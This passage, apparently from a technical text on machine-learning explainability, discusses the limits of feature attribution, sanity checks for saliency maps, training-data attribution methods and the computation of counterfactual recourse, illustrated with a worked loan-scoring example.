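*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model. This does not help with a model already in use, and even when methods agree, their explanations may not answer the user's question.

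### Different models with the same score

People often read an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods this reading can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the whole gap from the reference, the property called efficiency for Shapley values.
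- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone and compares an applicant earning 36 with a reference person earning 50. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the reference person's score. The table shows three possible models, each of which connects the given points with straight lines.

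| Model | Score at 36 | Score at 41 | Score at 50 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 41 | 50 | −14 | +5 |
| B | 36 | 31 | 50 | −14 | −5 |
| C | 36 | 41 | 36 | 0 | +5 |

Income has the same attribution in models A and B, but a small raise would help the applicant in A and hurt them in B. In model C, income has an attribution of zero even though a raise would help. Because of linearity, the same construction works for models with many features.

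The theorem requires some reference cases to lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as 50 does here. It also requires the class of possible models to be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Bilodeau and colleagues frame the result as a test in which a user sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the input. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's worst-case chances of being right under each of the two behaviours. They prove that the two add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin achieves with 0.5 for each. The tasks covered include a simple form of recourse, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to improve the output, and detecting spurious features, such as checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects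 a diagnosis.

Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the eligibility rules of cancer trials, and took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. Bilodeau and colleagues cite this as a real case of the inference that the theorem undermines. Model C shows why the inference is not valid in general.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how models trained on real data usually behave, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment, for both recourse and spurious features. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image tests used single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about heatmaps that people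 read region by region.

Once the task is clear, querying the model directly can work better than using attribution scores. The applicant from the main example wanted to know whether closing two accounts would be enough for approval. One query with the remaining four accounts returns 36 − 16 + 10 = 30, which is still a refusal.

Checking a whole range of values takes more queries. Suppose that the output changes at most L times as fast as the feature, and that the user wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that never raises a false alarm and, with n random queries, detects such a change with a probability of at least

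1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a detection rate of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially when several features may change together. With ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 queries.

### Correlated features and retraining

Explanations can also conflict when a lender retrains its model. Suppose the lender records both yearly income and average monthly pay, which carry nearly the same information. Two training runs with different random seeds might produce models that predict defaults equally well, even though one relies mostly on yearly income and the other mostly on monthly pay.

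Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if one feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the same word for scores that add up.)

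A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say yearly income. If the ranking is stable, yearly income also comes first for the model that relies on monthly pay. But a ranking faithful to that model must put monthly pay first, so the ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once.

The argument assumes that the two models exist. Caraker and colleagues call this assumption the Rashomon property, after the Rashomon effect, in which many different models perform about equally well. They justify it for features that are interchangeable in the data, because swapping the roles of two such features in a model produces another model with the same average error and the opposite ranking of those features.

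The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and the central theorem needed no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. Their numerical results also depend on assumptions about how models use correlated features, and those assumptions fit less well. For boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, the basic formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9 the model will split on the favoured feature 5.26 times as often as on its partner. The measured ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth.

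Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also describe a credit model in which income ranks first after about half of the retraining runs and the debt-to-income ratio ranks first after the other half. An even split like this requires the two features to be about equally important on average, because a more important feature would come first more often.

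Their remedy is to train many models and average the importance scores. Interchangeable features then tie, so the ranking is stable but no longer complete. They recommend at least 25 models to bring the reversal rate below 1%. The average describes what models trained on this data tend to rely on, which is useful to a researcher studying the causes of default. However, it may misdescribe the particular model that refused an applicant.

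The theorem is about importance rankings across a whole model, but the same contradiction arises for one applicant's scores whenever two models rank them in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe an earlier result by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

### Randomisation tests of saliency maps

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces images much like some saliency maps. They proposed two tests of whether a method responds to what a network has learned.

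The parameter test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network has to memorise its training examples, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Because both methods multiply by the input image, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs of the scores changed almost at once, and the rank correlation computed with signs fell to zero. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable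 AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the failures came partly from the choice of images. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, even an untrained network's map may highlight the digit, which is also what the trained network's map should highlight. They added shapes to some images and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network needed, and its maps differed from those of an untrained network. They accept that a method used for debugging must depend on the model, but doubt that the tests can show which of two methods is better.

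Another problem, proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023), is that maps of pure random noise do extremely well on the usual similarity measure, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. The paper also shows that giving the upper layers random weights leaves much of the network's activity intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, changing the layers above them cannot make the grass affect the output, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In tests that blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the network's confidence, guided backpropagation clearly beat several methods that had done better under randomisation.

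Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the parameter test. One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Another randomises the entire network and measures how much more complex the map becomes. None of the ten attribution methods they tested was consistently best on the second version.

Failing a randomisation test on a particular task is thus a warning that needs a follow-up, and passing it proves little. Researchers still sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly after randomisation and takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees, but maps of random noise would have changed just as much.

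### Tasks that attribution can serve

Attribution can still be useful for a task that matches what the method computes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, wherever the gradient exists. They also note that every method they tested recovers the behaviour of a linear model. A lender can therefore use attribution with much more confidence on a linear scorecard than on a neural network.

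Attribution scores are also suited to dividing a stated gap. If the lender wants to know how the applicant's 36-point shortfall splits among three features, and accepts the Shapley rule and the reference person, then −20, −6 and −10 are the answer by definition. The numbers mean little without those choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

Developers can also use attribution to check whether a model uses a feature at all. A nonzero exact interventional Shapley value proves that it does, so the value of −10 for accounts shows that the loan model uses them. A value of zero is inconclusive, since accounts also get zero when the reference person has six of them. Conditional Shapley values are unsuitable for this task because they can be nonzero for features that the model ignores.

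Attribution can also narrow the search for words that affect a model's output. Testing every combination of words in a long document would take far too many queries, but a gradient method scores all the words in one backward pass. A developer can then delete the highest-scoring words and run the model again. For example, LIME gave "Posting" a high score in the newsgroup classifier, and removing the word from a few posts would test whether it affects the predictions. Low-scoring words need occasional checks too, since a low score does not show that a word has no effect.

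## How sample attribution traces a prediction to training examples

Feature attribution takes the trained model as given, whereas sample attribution estimates how the applicant's score of 20 would differ if the lender had trained the model without a particular past borrower. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a prediction from removing that example and retraining the model. Computing it exactly takes one training run per example, so a lender with 100,000 past borrowers would need 100,000 runs. Most methods therefore estimate the effect without retraining for each example.

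### Influence functions

Suppose a lender predicts its loss on any default by averaging its losses on four past defaults, which were 10, 12, 14 and 40 thousand. The prediction is 19 thousand. Removing the loss of 40 thousand lowers it to 12 thousand, so the leave-one-out effect of that example is −7 thousand.

An influence function estimates the effect by changing the example's weight very slightly. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far unusual data points distort an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to deep learning. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review the derivation, which runs as follows:

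1. Training finds the parameters θ, the model's adjustable numbers, that minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The loss L measures the model's error on example zᵢ. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Give one example z a small extra weight ε. Training now minimises the average loss plus ε × L(z, θ), and the minimum shifts slightly.
3. The gradient must also be zero at the new minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
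4. By the chain rule, a prediction f changes at the rate −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). Removing the example takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n and the estimated effect is (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) measures how sensitive the example's loss is to each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves. Its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the average loss is flatter. The gradient ∇f(θ) converts that parameter change into a change in the prediction.

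In this example, the only parameter, θ, is the prediction itself. With the loss ½(z − θ)², the gradient for the training value 40 is 19 − 40 = −21. H and ∇f are both 1, so the estimate is −21/4 = −5.25.

| Example removed | New mean | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | +3 | +2.25 |
| 12 | 21.33 | +2.33 | +1.75 |
| 14 | 20.67 | +1.67 | +1.25 |
| 40 | 12 | −7 | −5.25 |

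The estimates are too small because the influence function extrapolates in a straight line from the initial rate of change, while the true rate increases. As the weight on 40 shrinks, the other three losses make up more of the total, so each further reduction moves the mean more. The rate of change is 21 at the start and 37.3 when the weight reaches zero. Each estimate here is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 75% with four examples but 99.9% with 1,000.

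The sign of a score depends on the convention. Zhu and Cangelosi measure how giving a training example more weight changes the loss, so a positive score marks an example that made the prediction worse. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

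### What changes for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one, so the Hessian H may have no inverse or may have negative curvature in some directions. The usual fix is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a damping constant to its diagonal.

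The repair also changes what the method estimates. The damped formula approximates the effect of adjusting the trained model to do worse on one example, with one penalty for moving its parameters and another for changing its outputs. This effect may differ from that of retraining without the example. The new target comes from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain it in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

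The Hessian's size is a separate difficulty, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. LiSSA, an iterative method, avoids building the matrix but often needs thousands of steps. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices. Researchers have used influence functions on language models with 52 billion parameters.

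### Other ways to estimate the effect

The table lists five alternatives, where n is the number of training examples.

| Method | What it computes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Similarity between the gradients of a training example and the prediction, added up over training | Gradients for all examples at several saved stages of training |
| Datamodels | A linear formula that predicts the output from the list of examples used in training | Many training runs on random subsets |
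| Data Shapley | The average effect of adding an example to a subset of the others | Up to 2ⁿ training runs for an exact answer |
| TRAK | An influence estimate from compressed gradients | Gradients for all examples in each of several models |
| MAGIC | The exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight | Three to five times the cost of training, for each prediction |

TracIn estimates how a training example affected the loss on a test case by adding up the effects of each training step on that example. A step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z). Because the step is small, the test loss changes by about −η∇L(test)·∇L(z), so it falls if the two gradients point the same way. The sum does not account for how later steps magnify or undo each change.

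Unrolling methods do follow the change through the later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, although most developers train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter and carries momentum between steps. They measured the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2, a small language model, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tested. For Llama 3.2-1B, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse.

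Datamodels and Data Shapley are both computed by retraining the model on subsets of the training data. Data Shapley applies the Shapley rule with training examples as the players, usually to divide credit for a model's overall performance. It can handle duplicates better than leave-one-out effects can. If two past borrowers have identical records, removing either one may change little because the other remains, so both seem unimportant under leave-one-out. Data Shapley also includes the effect of adding one of them to subsets that contain neither, which can be large.

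The results of retraining can also serve as training data for a method that needs less compute. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 random subsets and recorded the losses. They then trained a text encoder, AirRep, to predict which subsets would help with a given test case. Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times as efficiently as a comparable gradient method.

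TRAK reduces the computation by using a random projection to shrink each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand. The projection roughly preserves the similarities between gradients, and the curvature correction then requires only a small matrix.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead compute the derivative exactly. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, then work backwards through every training step. When they removed random sets of 1% of the examples used to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC is less accurate when 20% of the examples are removed, because an exact derivative still gives a straight-line prediction. For the four defaults, it would also give −5.25 instead of −7.

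MAGIC takes little compute for one prediction, but thousands of predictions take a lot because each needs its own pass back through training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute by taking one derivative for each weighted combination of predictions. It then estimates the scores for each prediction from a limited number of these combinations.

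### How researchers test the scores

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the most common way to check attribution scores against actual retraining. A researcher removes a random subset of the training data, predicts the effect by adding up the scores of the removed examples, and retrains the model to measure the true effect. After repeating this for many subsets, the researcher calculates the rank correlation between predicted and true effects, where 0 means no relationship.

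Removing two of the four defaults at a time gives six subsets.

| Examples removed | Sum of influence estimates | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | +4 | +8 |
| 10 and 14 | +3.5 | +7 |
| 12 and 14 | +3 | +6 |
| 10 and 40 | −3 | −6 |
| 12 and 40 | −3.5 | −7 |
| 14 and 40 | −4 | −8 |

The LDS is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is half the true size. A high LDS therefore supports the ranking of subsets but does not show that the predicted effect sizes are right.

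Researchers remove subsets rather than single examples because the effect of one example can disappear in the noise of retraining, as *RL-IF* (2026) notes for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing LDS requires hundreds of training runs, which is infeasible for large language models. On small fine-tuned models, Sun and colleagues measured an average LDS of 0.11 for TracIn, 0.18 for the best gradient method and 0.26 for AirRep, all far below what MAGIC achieved in its own tests.

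The tail-patch test needs less computation than retraining. It trains the model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measures how much the probability of the output changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, ran it on a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. The top example from TrackStar, a gradient method, changed the probability by 3.9%, compared with 1.6% for a random example and 159% for the top result of BM25, a standard keyword search. The test measures the effect of more training on an example, which may differ from the effect of never having trained on it. Berdoz and colleagues therefore also retrained models without the top examples, but for only four outputs.

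### Finding the source of a fact

Controlled evaluations test whether a method finds examples known to be relevant. For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the other model got wrong, then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

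The best results ranged from 30% for reflexives such as "himself" to 86% for quantifiers after "there". For facts, the share was at most 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. These rankings compared the right answer with a wrong one. A user asking about a real output may not be able to make that comparison. Keyword search found reflexives every time but did worse than the influence methods on facts.

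Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still related to the question. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Some of these may have helped the model learn the answer. Others probably ranked high because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which gives extra weight to a name in a very short text.

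In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, so the models could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents. When the number of documents stating each fact increased from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by distinctive names in the documents.

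Part of the problem was that the methods averaged over whole documents, although only a few tokens stated the fact. The usual training loss also gives little gradient to tokens the model already predicts confidently. The gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token, so a token predicted with 99% probability hardly counts. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and scored each document by its top tokens. These changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

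If 50 similar documents state the same fact, a low score for one of them can still be a correct leave-one-out estimate, because the model could learn the fact from the other 49. Finding the source of a statement and predicting the effect of deleting one document therefore require different rankings. This may partly explain why Jiao and colleagues found no method that was best on all their tasks, which included choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts. Simple text classifiers matched or beat attribution on some of these tasks.

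### Randomness and groups

Training usually starts from random parameters and presents the examples in random order, so retraining on the same data can change a prediction. A refused applicant could therefore ask what this particular model would have done without a particular past borrower in its training data, or what newly trained models would do on average without that borrower. MAGIC addresses the first question by fixing the randomness.

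Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue for looking at the whole range of predictions across training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one example barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. A score based on the average would have treated that example as unimportant. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even when the loss has many minima. This helps explain why influence functions can work on neural networks.

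Rankings from one training run may not predict those from another. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, and scored blocks of training text with MAGIC. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rank correlation between scores for the same blocks was never above 0.09. But worked examples and simple arithmetic facts remained the types of text with the most extreme scores.

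The same experiments showed that MAGIC's near-perfect results do not necessarily extend to training a language model from scratch. Over a full training run of about 30,000 steps, many scores grew too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their growth fixed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 steps in a larger model.

Adding up individual scores can also misestimate the effect of removing a group. If the lender had a second loss of 40, the mean of the five losses would be 23.2. Removing one 40 would change it by −4.2, but removing both would change it by −11.2, more than twice as much. Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect. The scores of worked examples averaged close to zero because helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled out. But when they deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved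 none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random data. The worked examples shared the format of the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

### Acting on the scores

A developer might use influence scores to try to change a model's behaviour by deleting harmful examples or giving helpful ones more weight. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Using EK-FAC, they selected the highest-scoring 2.5% and the lowest-scoring 2.5% of fine-tuning examples, then retrained after deleting each set or doubling its weight.

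The effects were unstable, sometimes went in the wrong direction and did not reliably exceed those of making the same change to random examples. The data order was fixed, so reshuffling cannot explain the failures. However, rewriting the answers to the selected questions shifted the models' behaviour as intended, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. The scores had identified examples where changing the content would matter, even though they did not predict the effect of removing those examples.

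### What a refused applicant could learn

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that three past borrowers did the most to lower the score. The list could reveal a mistake, such as a default recorded for a borrower who repaid in full, and the lender could then correct the entry and retrain the model. The list could also give the applicant grounds to object, for example if all three borrowed during a recession 15 years ago or took out a different kind of loan.

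The applicant would need to see the other borrowers' records to make either argument. Removing the names may not protect those borrowers' privacy, since a neighbour or relative could recognise an unusual combination of income, debt and default. The lender could check the records itself, but then the applicant would have to trust the lender's account of them.

A summary would protect the borrowers better. The lender might say that all three had incomes below 40 and more than four credit accounts. But an influence score is a single number for a whole record, so it does not show which part of the record affected the model. The three borrowers may have lowered the applicant's score because of their incomes, their accounts or some other feature they had in common, and the summary would be the lender's guess about the reason.

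The list also depends on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method whose results suit their claim. A lender could do this to make a refusal look justified. Even an honest lender could get the wrong names, and Sindlinger and colleagues list unwarranted blame as one possible harm of such errors.

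A correct list also doesn't show whether the applicant would have been approved without those borrowers in the training data. If each of the three had lowered the score by 3 points and the effects added up, a model trained without them would give the applicant 29, still 21 points short of approval.

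## How counterfactual explanations and recourse are computed

Computing a counterfactual explanation for the refused applicant means searching for inputs that score at least 50 and are as close as possible to the applicant's own.

Martens and Provost introduced counterfactual explanations in 2014, according to *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* (Greene, Martens and colleagues, 2023). They looked for words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult content. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made the idea popular in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, with a version that also handles numbers such as incomes and debts.

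### Searching for the closest approved applicant

Wachter and colleagues look for the input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual features, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures distance. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, the second penalises distance from x, and λ sets the balance between them.

The search is like training in reverse, because it holds the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the data. It has four steps:

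1. Give x′ random starting values.
2. Minimise the sum for a small λ, for example by gradient descent.
3. Raise λ and minimise again, until f(x′) is close enough to the target.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result, because a single search can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

Suppose only the applicant's income can change, and distance is the size of that change in thousands. For incomes of 40 or more, the score is income − 8, so with a target of 50 the sum is smallest at an income of 58 − 1/(2λ).

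| λ | Income found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 49 |
| 5 | 57.9 | 49.9 |

The result always falls slightly short because the squared penalty is tiny close to the target, while each extra thousand of income still adds the same distance. The lender would round the answer up to 58.

Gradient descent would not find the bonus for two to four accounts, because the gradient for accounts is zero at the applicant's current values. For a feature with only two possible values, Wachter and colleagues run one search with each value held fixed and keep the closer result. The same approach would work here. With accounts held at four, the search gives an income of 48.

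### What counts as close

Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its training values from their own median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies widely among people. The absolute values also tend to keep the number of changed features low. With squared differences, one change of 2 counts as 4 but two changes of 1 total only 2, so the search spreads the change over many features. With absolute differences, both total 2, so spreading the change doesn't lower the total.

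The choice matters a lot in practice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have to differ for each student to get an average prediction. The table shows the answers for one student with an above-average prediction.

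| | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual student | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The impossible GPA of −1.6 appeared because GPA has a much smaller range than the LSAT score, so even a change that was large for a GPA counted as a small distance.

For both Black students in the examples, the closest counterfactual changed their race to white, which shows that the predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students did not change race, although the same network produced their predictions. A counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is therefore no evidence that the model ignores that feature.

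### From explanation to recourse

A counterfactual that changes someone's race can expose discrimination, but it is useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search for an action a, a list of changes to the person's features, that solves

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x. It excludes changes to immutable features, such as birthplace, and reversals of features that can change in only one direction, such as becoming younger or losing a PhD.

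Researchers often add two further constraints, which Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) review in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*. Sparsity limits how many features may change. Plausibility requires the new profile to be realistic, for example by resembling people in the training data. A plausible profile can still be impossible for the person to attain. In the survey's example, the US refuses a visa to a Middle Eastern PhD student. Similar students from other countries get visas, but this student cannot change where they were born.

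Cost also differs from distance. The distance between two bank balances is the same in both directions, but saving $500 is harder than spending it.

The table gives three ways for the loan applicant to reach 50. The distances assume MADs of 12 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for accounts. Both cost columns assign 1 to each extra thousand of income and 2 to each account closed, and differ only in what they assign to each thousand of debt paid off.

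| New profile | Score | Distance | Cost if debt costs 2 | Cost if debt costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 58 | 58 − 8 + 0 = 50 | 1.83 | 22 | 22 |
| Income 48, 4 accounts | 48 − 8 + 10 = 50 | 2.00 | 16 | 16 |
| Income 40, no debt, 4 accounts | 40 − 0 + 10 = 50 | 3.33 | 24 | 12 |

Each profile is irreducible, meaning that making only some of its changes would still lead to a refusal. Greene and colleagues treat this as part of the definition of a counterfactual explanation. But the lender could truthfully give any of the three as the explanation. Under the MAD distance, the closest profile is the one that only raises income. At a debt cost of 2, the lowest-cost plan is to earn 48 and close two accounts, for a total of 16. At 0.5, it is to clear the debt, close two accounts and earn 40, for a total of 12. The lowest-cost plan changes at the point where paying off a thousand of debt costs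 the same as earning a thousand more.

The constraints can also rule out every action that would change the decision. If the applicant's income cannot rise, paying off all the debt and closing two accounts gives only 36 + 10 = 46, which is not enough for approval, so this applicant has no recourse under the model.

### Integer programming for linear models

A linear classifier adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight, and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold. For such models, Ustun and colleagues write the recourse problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

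1. List the values that each changeable feature could take, and work out the cost of moving to each.
2. Give every listed value a variable that equals 1 if the plan uses it and 0 if not, and allow only one value per feature.
3. Require the weighted changes to add up to at least the person's shortfall.
4. Have a standard solver find the cheapest combination.

The solver either returns the plan that takes the least effort or proves that no combination of the listed values works. In the experiments this took less than 0.1 seconds per person. The proof is useful because most other methods cannot distinguish a person who has no recourse from one whose recourse the search missed. The proof covers only the listed values, so Ustun and colleagues recommend wide limits on features such as income.

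The loan formula is nonlinear but splits into linear pieces. For incomes of 40 or more, if the accounts are coded as a yes-or-no feature, the score is income − debt + 10 × (2 to 4 accounts). With a debt cost of 2, a solver would return the plan with a total cost of 16. In the piece for incomes below 40, it would prove that no plan exists, because even an applicant with no debt and the full bonus scores less than 50.

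Ustun and colleagues also use the solver to produce a "flipset", a list of alternative plans that a lender could attach to a refusal notice. After finding the lowest-cost plan, they forbid that combination of features and solve again. For flipsets, they define the cost of raising a feature from percentile p to percentile q as |log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]|, which is 0.11 for a move from the 50th to the 55th percentile and 0.69 for a move from the 90th to the 95th.

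To audit a whole model, they instead measure the largest percentile shift that a plan requires in any one feature. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, they trained linear models with increasingly strong penalties for using many features. The test error hardly changed, but the median shift rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost all recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. A feature for recent defaults would have avoided this. In another dataset, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median shift for young adults from 0.14 to 0.66.

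The solver enforces only the constraints someone has entered. For the second dataset, Ustun and colleagues allowed every feature except age and number of dependents to change, so one flipset for a 28-year-old included increasing the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one.

### Sets of different counterfactuals

An applicant who cannot follow one plan may be able to follow another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together. It minimises

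average loss(cᵢ) + λ₁ × average distance(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The loss is zero once a counterfactual is safely past the decision threshold. A squared penalty would keep moving every counterfactual towards a predicted probability of 100%, resulting in larger changes than approval requires.

The last term rewards variety among the counterfactuals. K is a matrix whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them), and det(K) is its determinant. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, so the reward grows quickly at first and then levels off.

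After the search, DiCE takes the numerical features that changed only slightly and restores their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision stays favourable. This reduces the number of features changed.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, lending, credit risk and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even in sets of ten. On the bail data, a search restarted from ten random points produced mostly duplicates and failures. Because DiCE also sought variety, its counterfactuals were further from the person's original data than those of methods that minimised distance alone.

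They also trained a very simple classifier on the original case and at most ten counterfactuals. It predicted the model's decisions on nearby cases about as well as LIME's linear approximation, which used 5,000 samples. The classifier stood in for a person who reasons carefully from the examples, and they did not test people.

Without constraints, DiCE can make absurd suggestions. For a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, one suggestion for reaching an income above $50,000 was to become a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Users can prevent this by holding features fixed or limiting their ranges. DiCE also treats features as independent, so it may suggest a higher degree together with a lower age. It remains a standard baseline, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

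### Searching with queries alone

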